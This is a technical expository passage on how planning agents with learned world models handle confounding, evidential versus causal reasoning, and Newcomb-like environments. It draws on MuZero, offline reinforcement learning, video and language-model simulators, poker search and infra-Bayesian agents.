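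Part of the defence applies to MuZero even if it does not deliberate about itself. MuZero's choice depends on its observations, its network parameters and some random numbers. The model receives the observations, so at the root of the search an action gives no further evidence about anything that influenced the choice through those observations, provided the representation function has kept the relevant details. The model does not receive the parameters, so the defence offers no such assurance if a predictor has examined them.

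## Models learned from other agents' behaviour

MuZero learns from its own play. Many newer planners instead use models trained on offline data, a fixed set of records that usually comes from other agents, such as drivers, game players or robot operators. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, work out when the associations in such records equal the effects of actions.

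### When an association equals an effect

Rewards come after actions, so they cannot cause them. The probability of a reward given an action can therefore differ from the action's effect only if something unobserved influences both. Schulte and Poupart's central lemma is that conditioning on every direct cause of the action removes the difference. If the variables X include all direct causes of the action A, then for any outcome Y

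P(Y | X, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X, A = a)

The do-operator cuts the links from those causes to the action. Once the learner knows their values, the action gives no further information about them, so cutting the links changes nothing. An unobserved cause is harmless if it influences only the action, like the random numbers used for exploration.

A learner meets the condition if it observes everything on which the acting agent based its choices. Schulte and Poupart apply this equal-observation condition to the usual settings of reinforcement learning:

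| Setting | Are associations causal? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online: the agent learns from its own actions, including stored ones | Yes | A program that plays a video game |
| On-policy: the agent evaluates the policy that produced the data | Yes | An agent that checks how well it currently plays |
| Offline, with everything relevant visible to both agents | Yes | Masters' games of Go, from which DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned |
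| Offline, with some things hidden from both agents alike | Yes | Driving records that contain all the driver saw |
| Offline, where the acting agent saw more than the learner | Not in general | Driving records without tail lights |

In the driving example, people brake when the tail light of the car in front comes on. The learner's data come from a drone that recorded the cars' positions but not their lights.

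To see how this could affect a planner, suppose, using invented figures, that the car in front brakes in 10% of the recorded moments and that drivers brake only then. In those moments, braking still leads to a near miss 5% of the time, and not braking would lead to one 50% of the time.

| Action | Near misses in the records | Near misses if the action is set from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5% | 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% |
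| Don't brake | 0% | 0.1 × 50% = 5% |

A planner that minimises near misses according to the records never brakes, even though not braking is ten times as dangerous as braking. If the model's inputs included the tail light, its forecasts would be correct in every situation the records cover.

### What-if questions and hindsight questions

Schulte and Poupart distinguish two kinds of question about actions not taken. A what-if question asks what a different action would have led to: "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" A hindsight question also uses the actual outcome: "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?"

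In their example, a player near the goal shoots only when healthy. A shot scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each is healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who cannot see the player's health finds that half of all shots score. If the coach ordered a shot, it would score with probability only 1/4, because the player might be injured. If the player has just held back, a shot would have scored with probability 0, because the player must have been injured.

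Players know their own health. For a healthy player, the chance that a shot scores is 1/2 whether the player chooses it or the coach orders it, so ordinary conditional probabilities are enough to predict what would happen if the player shot, but not to answer hindsight questions. If a healthy player keeps the ball and the team scores a moment later, the goal shows that the goalkeeper was unfit, so an earlier shot would have scored with probability 1. To calculate this, the learner needs a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable follows from its causes, including unobserved ones.

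Planners use the model for what-if predictions, because they run before the outcome exists. MuZero Reanalyze does the same when it searches again from stored positions, because it gives the model only the observations up to that move. Hindsight can still help in training. Schulte and Poupart cite experiments in which an agent learned faster from simulated transitions that took the real outcome into account.

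### Does an agent know the causes of its own actions?

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning online always meets the equal-observation condition, because it is transparent to itself. They discuss a counterexample from Elias Bareinboim in which a gambler's choices depend on how drunk the gambler is. People may be unaware of such influences, but Schulte and Poupart consider this unlikely for a program, because its interface defines its possible inputs and therefore the causes of its outputs.

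This is a good answer for most programs, but an interface can leave things out. For example, a search that stops after a fixed time completes fewer passes on a busy computer, and the same load might also slow a robot's motors. The observations also omit the network parameters, which matters only if something else in the environment depends on them, as a predictor's forecast would.

The difference in information is larger between the agent and its model. MuZero had access to the screens on which it based each stored action, but its dynamics function does not receive the screens that came after the root. The same kind of difference inflated the value of hugging in FuzzyBear. The planning equations in Schulte and Poupart's paper avoid this problem because they predict a new observation at each step and update the agent's beliefs before the next action. The paper's claim therefore holds for models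 of that form and for MuZero's model at the root of the search, but it can fail deeper in the tree, even though the agent learns entirely from its own experience.

### What offline records leave open

Larger datasets do not solve the coach's problem. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that environments with different hidden causes can produce identical records and still respond differently to interventions. In the coach's records, half of the players near the goal shoot, and half of those score. Let x be the chance that the others would have scored if they had shot. Then

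P(goal | do(shoot)) = ½ × ½ + ½ × x

The records contain no information about x, so the answer could be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. An ordinary model returns 1/2, which amounts to assuming that the players who held back were as likely to score as those who shot. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses the worst case that fits the data, which here is 1/4. This happens to be correct because injured players never score.

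Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists three conditions under which P(Y | H, A) equals P(Y | H, do(A)), where H is the history available to the learner:

- **Consistency.** Setting an action from outside leads to the same outcome as when the demonstrator chose it.
- **Conditional exchangeability.** Given the history, no hidden factor links the action to the outcome.
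- **Positivity.** Every action that the planner might consider has some chance of appearing in the records for that history.

Yu also proves that in some environments, every learner restricted to records does badly in the worst case, while a single well-chosen experiment would let it act perfectly. For example, suppose a demonstrator always takes action A, which gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The records are the same in both worlds, but trying B once would show which world the learner is in. A learner that has only the records and takes B with probability q falls short of the best action by an average of 0.5 × (1 − q) in the first world and 0.5 × q in the second, so its average shortfall must be at least 0.25 in one of them.

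When demonstrators nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, a model may stop using the action it receives. *AnyGoal* (2026) shows that such a model can fit its data by predicting what usually happens next under the demonstrators' policy. A planner that queries the model then gets almost the same predicted future for every candidate action.

### Sequence models that mistake their actions for evidence

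*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related error that can arise when sequence models, which predict the next item in a series, are used for control. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In records of the expert's choices, whichever box is opened always contains the prize, but someone who does not know where the prize is has only a 1/2 chance of finding it.

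A model trained on these records and then used to choose actions picks a box at random. It treats the choice as if the expert had made it, so it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The same model would mislead a planner. Suppose the prize is worth +1 and the frog −1, and the agent can look inside a box before choosing, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The model predicts +1 for opening either box without looking. Even if it correctly predicts 0.9 for looking first, the planner opens a box without looking and earns 0 on average.

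Ortega and colleagues also had a model imitate an expert over 20 rounds with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. When the model treated its own earlier choices as the expert's, it tended to repeat them. In one run it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although machine 1 was best. When it treated those choices as interventions, it tried more machines and had mostly settled on the best one by the end of each of the three runs shown.

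According to Ortega and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the error because it treats an action as an index that selects a probability distribution, not as a random event with causes of its own. MuZero's dynamics function also takes actions as inputs in this way. But taking actions as inputs does not prevent the error if the training data come from a better-informed expert. A network fitted to the records of the two boxes would still predict an outcome with certainty for each action.

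Their remedy requires an expert during training. The agent acts, the expert reveals what it would have done, and the training procedure penalises the agent for giving that action a low probability. How to get the same result from stored demonstrations was still an open problem in 2021. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested a partial solution in a game where experts set 15 switches to a code they knew. A model could learn to infer at most ten of the settings, because the last five depended on something only the experts saw. Training the model further on its own attempts reduced the delusion. The hidden information no longer influenced the actions in those attempts, which brings the case closer to online learning.

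### Whose choices the records describe

An agent that follows EDT conditions on its own act. These models estimate P(outcome | action), which makes their errors look evidential, but they estimate it from records of what happened when someone else acted.

Suppose an EDT planner drives the car and cannot see tail lights. It takes into account that its decision to brake does not depend on the light, so it does not treat braking as evidence that the car in front is slowing down. It estimates a 0.5% chance of a near miss if it brakes and a 5% chance if it does not, so it brakes. A CDT planner would also brake, so the planner that never brakes follows neither theory.

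A model trained on records of other agents can still give the evidential answer if those agents are similar to the learner in the relevant way. Suppose a model learns from people who faced Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and a planner using its forecasts takes one box. If the predictor is equally accurate about the planner, those forecasts are the correct evidential values. If the predictor can read only people and guesses at random about programs, taking both boxes earns the planner $1,000 more on average, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. The code, the model and the choice are the same in both cases. Whether the choice fits EDT depends on how accurately the predictor predicts the planner, and that information is not in the records of people's play.

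### Video models used for planning

Two systems use models trained largely on human behaviour. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that controls robot arms. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Minecraft.

| | V-JEPA 2 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | Over 1 million hours of internet video without actions | 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft |
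| Data with actions | Under 62 hours of people operating a robot arm remotely | The same recordings, though 100 hours of action labels nearly suffice |
| Source of the actions | Calculated from the arm's measured movement | Logged keyboard and mouse inputs |
| How the agent uses the model | Searches for actions at every step | Trains a policy on simulated play, then acts without search |
| Results | Picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65% | Found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games |

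V-JEPA 2's developers give the planner a picture of the goal. The planner samples possible movements and uses the model to predict what the camera would show after each. It keeps the movements whose predicted result is closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, and the search starts again. In a comparison with another video model, the planner tested 800 samples in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action.

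In the one example Assran and colleagues give where the correct movement is known, the model favoured a movement only about half as long. They also found that the model's predictions depended on the camera's position, and they tried several positions by hand before choosing one.

Calculating actions from movement could introduce a further bias. If an operator pushed the arm against an obstacle and the arm did not move, the data would record no action. The model would therefore learn mainly from movements that succeeded, and might predict that the arm reaches a point that the obstacle blocks. The recordings do include failed attempts at tasks, which should make the model less likely to overestimate success on whole tasks.

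Dreamer 4 avoids this problem by using logged inputs. Its developers also took two precautions against confusing players' behaviour with the effects of their actions. The world model does not receive the player's current task, so it cannot predict success just because the player is attempting that task. It also learns only from a uniform sample of play, whereas half of the policy's training sequences show players completing a task. Hafner and colleagues say they used the uniform sample "to avoid optimistic generations".

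Hiding the task does not violate the lemma in Minecraft, because the task affects the outcome only through the player's actions. Wanting a diamond may change where a player digs, but it does not change where the diamonds are. A player's memory is a more likely confounder. The model receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play, while a player may dig towards a diamond seen a minute ago. In the recordings, digging in that direction would then succeed more often than it would for an agent that had not seen the diamond.

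Hafner and colleagues asked a person to complete 16 tasks inside each model's simulated game. The person could complete 14 in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in a rival model, Oasis. After the person had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that nobody had built. One plausible explanation is that people who place a few blocks usually keep building, so the model predicted typical behaviour instead of the effect of the inputs it received.

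Other systems use a coded tree search closer to MuZero's. *WorldPlanner* (2025) runs Monte Carlo tree search on a video model. Each branch is a short sequence of actions proposed by a trained policy. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) samples several actions from its policy at each state and several next states for each action, and keeps the tree shallow so that prediction errors do not build up. Taking proposals from a policy mostly limits the search to familiar actions. This helps where the data lack variety, but it doesn't reveal what the people in the recordings knew.

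### Over-optimism about actions that fail

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) points out that robot data contain far more successes than failures. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example of the result, in which a video model was told that the robot fails to lift a milk carton but generated a clean, convincing lift.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias in published robot models. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and then executed the altered actions to see whether they worked. On one set of simulated tasks, a model trained further on its official data still gave a success-like score to about 80% of 484 action sequences that had failed.

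Training on the altered demonstrations, both failed and successful, lowered this to between 30% and 43% in four runs, with an average of 38%. In the run with the lowest figure, the chance that the model ranked a random success above a random failure rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 74%, but the model also rated 38% of successes as failures, up from 31%. On a physical robot arm, a model trained only on successes produced success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 10 for a repaired model.

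A model can have a low rate of optimism and still forecast poorly. On another set of tasks, the models mistook only 2.5% of failures for successes, but they also rated about 99% of successes as failures. Better forecasts also did not raise the simulated robot's success rate. On average, the robot completed 98.7% of its tasks with the released model, 96.8% after further training on official data alone, and 96.6% after the repair.

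The kind of failure also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared altered demonstrations with an equal number of failures from the robot's own new attempts. The average gap between the model's scores for successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the robot's own failures. Their explanation is that a model trained on only one action from each starting point can fit its data without learning how another action would have turned out.

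The experiments do not show how much of the bias comes from missing failures and how much from information that operators had and the model lacked. Altering demonstrations helps with both problems, because the experimenters chose the changes without regard to what the operator knew. When either problem is possible, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends the same kind of test, which involves resetting the scene, executing the alternative actions, and comparing the results with the forecasts.

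### Language models as simulators

Agents that browse websites or use software can use a language model to predict the result of an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this approach, describes two uses. As a simulator, the model predicts what would follow each candidate action, and a search procedure compares the predictions. As a verifier, it screens or rewrites an action that the agent has proposed.

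Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. This text describes actions but usually doesn't record what the writer observed before acting. *WebATLAS* (2025) warns that language models used to predict the results of actions are prone to invent them, because nobody trained the models specifically for that task. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to pick out the actions that make sense in a situation and expands the search tree only with those. In a task with three blocks on a table, this made the search more efficient but also biased it, because the search never tries an action that the model has ruled out.

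Text can confound a model in the same way as video. People who visit a doctor are more often ill than people who do not, and stories about them reflect this. But text also contains explanations, instructions and reports of experiments, from which a model can learn that the visit does not cause the illness. A developer could ask about "a patient who went to the doctor" or about "a person chosen by lottery and sent to the doctor", and a good model's answers should differ. Because the wording of the prompt is part of the planner's code, developers may be able to choose between an evidential and a causal query, provided the model's answers to both are accurate. MuZero's developers cannot make this choice by changing the search alone.

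Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, notes that in language models the policy and the world model are the same network. That network may then both propose an action and predict its result, and in a longer search its earlier proposals become part of its input. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model should treat its own proposals as interventions, but a standard language model treats them like any other text. Suppose the search proposes typing a randomly guessed password. In most text, someone who types a password knows it, so the most likely continuation is a successful login, and the search would give the guess a high score.

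## Environments that predict the agent's policy

Other drivers may start to cut in front of a self-driving car that always gives way. Bell and colleagues use this example to introduce environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style to expect, so they treat the car the same every day, and the drop in accidents on careful days outweighs the longer journeys. If the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn to expect this and take advantage of it. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment could not reveal this because it varied the car's actions but not its reputation.

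### Predicting the action or the policy

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast can depend on the agent's action or on its policy. An action-reading predictor foresees the agent's actual action with some fixed accuracy, even if the agent decides by a random draw. A policy-reading predictor knows only the probability of each action. It might have a copy of the agent's program but not the random numbers the program will draw.

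Bell and colleagues use smaller sums than usual for Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If an action-reading predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and taking both earns 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6. If an agent tries each option many times, its records will show these averages. A reward model trained on those records predicts 9 and 6, so a search that picks the option with the higher prediction takes one box. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can describe the version with an action-reading predictor.

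With an action-reading predictor, the model learns E[U | a] and not E[U | do(a)], even from random actions. Random exploration normally works like an intervention because the random numbers influence only the action. But this predictor foresees the random draw, so the numbers also influence the contents of the box.

With a policy-reading predictor, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the opaque box is then full with probability p, and the average rewards are:

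- One box: 10p
- Both boxes: 10p + 5
- The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| p | One box | Both boxes | Policy as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But an agent that always takes one box earns 10, while an agent that always takes both earns 5.

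In these environments, exploration acts as an intervention. The predictor makes its forecast without knowing the random draw that selects the agent's action, so among games played under the same policy, the action is independent of the forecast. The agent's reward model therefore learns each action's causal effect on reward.

Bell and colleagues consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, but anyone who has its source code can predict the probabilities of its actions. If calculating them exactly is too hard, a predictor can estimate them by running the program many times and counting how often it takes each action.

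### Why learners settle on ratifiable policies

Suppose a learner starts by taking one box and explores by taking both in 10% of games. It records an average reward of 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it switches. Now it takes both boxes in 90% of games and records an average of 1 for one box and 6 for both, so it has no reason to switch back. By following its accurate records, it has reduced its average reward from 9.5 to 5.5.

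Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable policies explains why. It covers value-based, model-free agents, which keep an estimate Q of the future reward from each action in each state and use these estimates to choose. The theorem has two conditions:

- **Greedy choice in the limit.** The probability that the agent takes an action with the highest Q, or very nearly the highest, approaches 1.
- **Accurate values in the limit.** If the policy settles down, Q approaches the true value of each action under that policy.

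If such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the agent keeps visiting. If another action were better given the policy it had converged to, the Q values would come to reflect the difference and the agent would switch to that action, so the policy would not have converged. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

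The accuracy condition holds for several standard learning rules, including Q-learning, if the agent stores its values in a table, tries every action infinitely often, and uses suitable learning rates. The environment's response must also change smoothly with the policy. Bell and colleagues prove that every environment that responds smoothly in this way has at least one ratifiable policy.

If the agent doesn't explore forever, the theorem shows only that all the actions it continues to take must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state meets this condition, including always taking one box. An agent that stops exploring early enough could keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would have earned 15.

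A ratifiable policy can be good or bad. In one coordination game, an agent plays against an opponent that follows the same policy, and each player earns 2 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and nothing otherwise. Always picking A is ratifiable, but so is always picking B, which earns half as much. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, picking each move a third of the time.

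*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) tests standard algorithms in a wider class of environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other situations. In one of them, a button appears on 25% of turns. Pushing it gives a reward of +1, and leaving it alone gives −1. On the other turns, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates the agent to determine whether it would have pushed a button if one had been there, and gives −1 if so and +1 if not. Always pushing the button averages −0.5 per turn, and never pushing it averages +0.5.

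All four algorithms had negative average scores over 100,000 steps. Q-learning and DQN, which learn action values, scored −0.45 and −0.47. A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly, scored −0.50 and −0.24. An agent that pushed about 74% of buttons would get PPO's score. Whenever a button is present, pushing it earns 2 more than leaving it alone, and nothing in the agents' experience connects this choice with their losses on the other turns.

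### Problems in which the policy never settles

Death in Damascus is an older problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the agent will be in and will go there tomorrow. Bell and colleagues give the agent 10 for surviving and make the prediction depend on its policy. An agent that always picks the same city earns 0. Picking each city half the time earns 5 on average and is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

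Many learners use ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally takes a random one. Such an agent never mixes evenly between two cities, so it cannot converge if it keeps exploring. It stays in Damascus until Aleppo looks better, moves to Aleppo until Damascus looks better, and so on.

A softmax agent makes the probability of each action rise smoothly with its Q value, so it can randomize between actions. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which the agent earns 5 instead of 0 if Death finds it in Aleppo. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Over many thousands of runs, the agent reliably found this policy if its randomness declined slowly enough.

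Softmax agents can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but an agent close to that mixture learns to move away from it. They prove that its policy almost surely never converges. In another example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does, and it loses 10 for a defeat but gains only 1 for a win. Experiments suggest, though Bell and colleagues could not prove it, that ε-greedy agents play each move for longer and longer before switching, so the share of games in which they play each move never settles.

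### From action values to a learned reward model

Bell and colleagues left model-based agents to future work. Much of their argument also applies to a planner like MuZero's, because the proof does not depend on where the values come from. It requires that the values become accurate if the policy settles, and that the agent follows them.

In the one-decision game, MuZero's search compares two predicted rewards. If the agent's probability p of taking one box settled at some value, and its stored games came to consist of play at that value, the reward model would learn to predict 10p for taking one box and 10p + 5 for taking both. The search would then favour taking both boxes, so p could only settle close to 0.

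MuZero does not quite meet the condition of greedy choice, because it samples its action from the visit counts, but this makes little difference in this game. The gap of 5 is at least a third of the range the search uses to rescale its values. With equal priors and 50 passes, "both boxes" gets at least 40 of them, and at a temperature of 0.25 the agent takes both boxes more than 99% of the time.

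A learned model needs exploration to be accurate, just as a table does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent learning from its own behaviour learns the value of the actions it takes, but not of those it never takes. If MuZero always took one box, its network would have no data about taking both and could predict any reward for doing so. If the predicted reward were below 10, the agent would keep taking one box. This is the same result as the theorem's weaker conclusion, except that the network's untested prediction replaces an untested table entry.

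Games with several decisions need a further step, because the search revises later actions as well as the next one. If the environment's response to the agent's current policy is held fixed, as if the predictor would never update its forecast, the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is optimal in the process it gives rise to, so even an exhaustive search of an accurate model would find nothing better. If the policy is not ratifiable, a thorough enough search finds an improvement and the policy changes. This step assumes that the model is accurate everywhere the search reaches. The confounding in FuzzyBear shows that a model like MuZero's can be inaccurate deeper in the tree.

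The argument so far concerns the end of learning. While the policy is still changing, the stored games come from a mixture of policies, and this can reverse the forecasts. Suppose half of the records come from a period with p = 0.9 and half from a period with p = 0.1:

| Records | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Period with p = 0.9 | 9 | 14 |
| Period with p = 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Both periods together | 8.2 | 6.8 |

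Most of the one-box games come from the first period, when the box was usually full. The policy is therefore a confounder. A network trained on the combined records favours taking one box, although taking both was better in each period.

This reversal occurs as long as the first period supplies between about 17% and 83% of the records. Suppose an agent explores in 10% of games, weights all its past games equally and starts within this range. It takes one box until the share of records from one-boxing periods passes 83%, then takes both until the share drops back, and so on. It earns about 8.8 per game on average, compared with 5.5 for an agent that has settled on both boxes. An agent that starts below 17% never leaves the two-boxing policy.

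The theorem allows this because the policy never converges. But the pattern depends on continued exploration. Bell and colleagues prove that once exploration dies away, any actions that keep a fixed share of the agent's choices must be equally good when always taken, and 10 and 5 are not equally good.

MuZero trains on games played by several recent versions of itself, so its records contain some of this mixture whenever its policy is changing. The amount depends on how long it stores games and how quickly it learns. The data store can therefore affect whether the agent takes one box, even when the planner and network design stay the same.

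### Giving the policy to the model

A developer could remove this confounder by giving the network p as an input. This is a practical version of the tickle defence, in which the policy is the tickle. For any given p, the forecasts would then differ by 5, and the search would take both boxes.

The planner could also use the same network to compare whole policies by varying p, instead of comparing actions at the agent's current p. It would compute a value of 5 + 5p for each policy, which is highest at p = 1, so it would always take one box. When the model accepts policies as inputs, the planner's code therefore determines the choice.

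This difference is between evaluating acts and evaluating policies, not between EDT and CDT. In MacDermott and colleagues' table, an agent that evaluates its policy takes one box whether it conditions on the policy or intervenes on it.

To learn such a model, the agent would have to try different policies. It could keep one value of p for a series of games, record the average, and then try another. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies of learning in Newcomblike problems mostly assigned values directly to policies, and usually found that the learner converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They also mention recent work on networks that predict an agent's reward from its policy, but are unsure how practical this would be. A policy for a large game specifies what to do in every situation, so it is a far larger input than a single move.

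### Poker as a working case

Poker programs already have to deal with actions whose value depends on the policy. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player picks scissors. The best policy plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does the same, every move has an average value of 0.

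An AlphaZero-style search that looks one move ahead assigns each of the three moves a value of 0 and cannot work out how often to play each one. Rock is worth 0 to a player who picks it 40% of the time, but −1 to a player who always picks it, because an opponent who knew this would always play paper.

In poker, a policy also determines how much an action reveals. If a player raises only with strong hands, the opponent can infer from a raise that the hand is strong. If the player raises with every hand, a raise reveals nothing about the hand. A sensible opponent therefore responds differently in the two cases, even though the raise itself looks the same.

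ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, searches over policies. They explain the idea with a game in which each of two players gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players cannot see their own cards. Each player instead announces a policy, which gives the probability of every action with every possible card, and a referee who sees the cards draws the action from those probabilities. Everyone can then update the probability of each card from the announced policy and the action drawn. The two versions are strategically the same if the players know each other's policies.

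A move in the new game is a list of 156 probabilities, one for each of the three actions with each of the 52 cards. The state, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, includes 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. It has a single well-defined value in any two-player zero-sum game, unlike a history of bets.

There are too many such moves to list, so ReBeL searches a limited number of moves ahead and improves whole policies step by step. A trained value network estimates the value of the belief states where the search stops, and the results of each search are used to train the network further. Brown and colleagues prove that the method approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

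ReBeL's developers give it the rules, whereas MuZero learns its model. *SkyNet* (2026) notes that MuZero's original design does not address hidden information. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) adapts the design to handle it. Its agent trains with a simulator and then plans during play with only a learned model and its own observations. The model also covers other hands that the player might have held. If a player with two kings considered only the cases in which it holds two kings, the simulated opponent would in effect know its hand.

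These poker programs show that search over policies can work on a large scale, but poker does not test whether an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, the policy that does best against an opponent who knows it is also an equilibrium policy, so each action it uses is a best response to the opponent's equilibrium policy. In the policy-reading version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to take one box, which is not ratifiable because taking both boxes is the best response once the prediction is fixed. A planner therefore has to choose between the best policy and a ratifiable one.

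### An infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does take one box. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. When the agent cannot sensibly assign probabilities to a set of hypotheses, it evaluates each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis in the set and chooses the policy that scores highest.

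In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It forecasts one box with probability

f(p) = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The average reward of a policy is 10 × f(p) + (1 − p). This rises with p if 10 × (2α − 1) is greater than 1, so the accuracy α must be above 0.55. The agent computes the value of each policy on a list and picks the policy with the highest value. In simulations, it always took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when α was below 0.55.

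The title of the paper might suggest that the worst-case rule is responsible. But the developers wrote the whole reward table and the predictor's accuracy into the world model, so there was nothing to learn and no set of rival hypotheses. With a single hypothesis, as Aryal and colleagues explain, the worst-case rule becomes ordinary expected value. The table below applies the substitution test to their design, with an accuracy of 0.9:

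| Change to the agent | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2 | One box |
| Expected value replaces the worst-case rule | 9 | 2 | One box |
| The planner compares acts, with its policy fixed at p = 0.5 | 5 | 6 | Both boxes |
| In the world model, the forecast is one box half the time, whatever the policy | 5 | 6 | Both boxes |

The agent takes one box because its planner varies the policy and its world model connects the policy to the forecast. Both parts are necessary, and people wrote both. Under the worst-case rule, an agent that compared acts instead of policies and had no idea whether the box was full would assume it was empty and take both boxes, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

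Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent takes one box for the correct reason, and that an EDT agent would do so for a different reason. In this experiment, however, their agent only compares the average reward of each policy, and an EDT agent that evaluated policies would do the same calculation. Their design also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, because its list of policies includes some that randomize between actions.

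The worst-case rule does matter in the other experiments. In one, the better of two options sometimes carried a trap with a penalty of 1,000. When nearly all worlds had the trap but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out believing that few did, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible reward, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs.

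### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with a single predictive model that covers both the environment and their own future actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's policy and any other agents. The agent plans like Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential planner, treating each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in.

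The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each gives probability c to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy and otherwise treats the opponent as unrelated. If an unrelated opponent would cooperate with probability x, the agent expects:

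- Cooperate: 2 × [c + (1 − c)x]
- Defect: 1 + 2 × (1 − c)x

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. A causal planner with the same beliefs would expect the opponent to cooperate with the same probability y whether the planner cooperates or defects. Its expected payoff would be 2y for cooperating and 1 + 2y for defecting, so it would defect.

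The agents can also learn to cooperate. Suppose c starts at 0.3, half of all policies (weighted by the agent's prior beliefs) defect in the first round, and a quarter defect in both of the first two. Both agents defect at first. Identical moves are more likely from copies than from unrelated agents, so c rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46 after one round and 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.63 after two. Both agents cooperate from the third round on. If c starts too low, they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting value because a universe with two copies of one agent takes less information to describe than a universe with two different agents.

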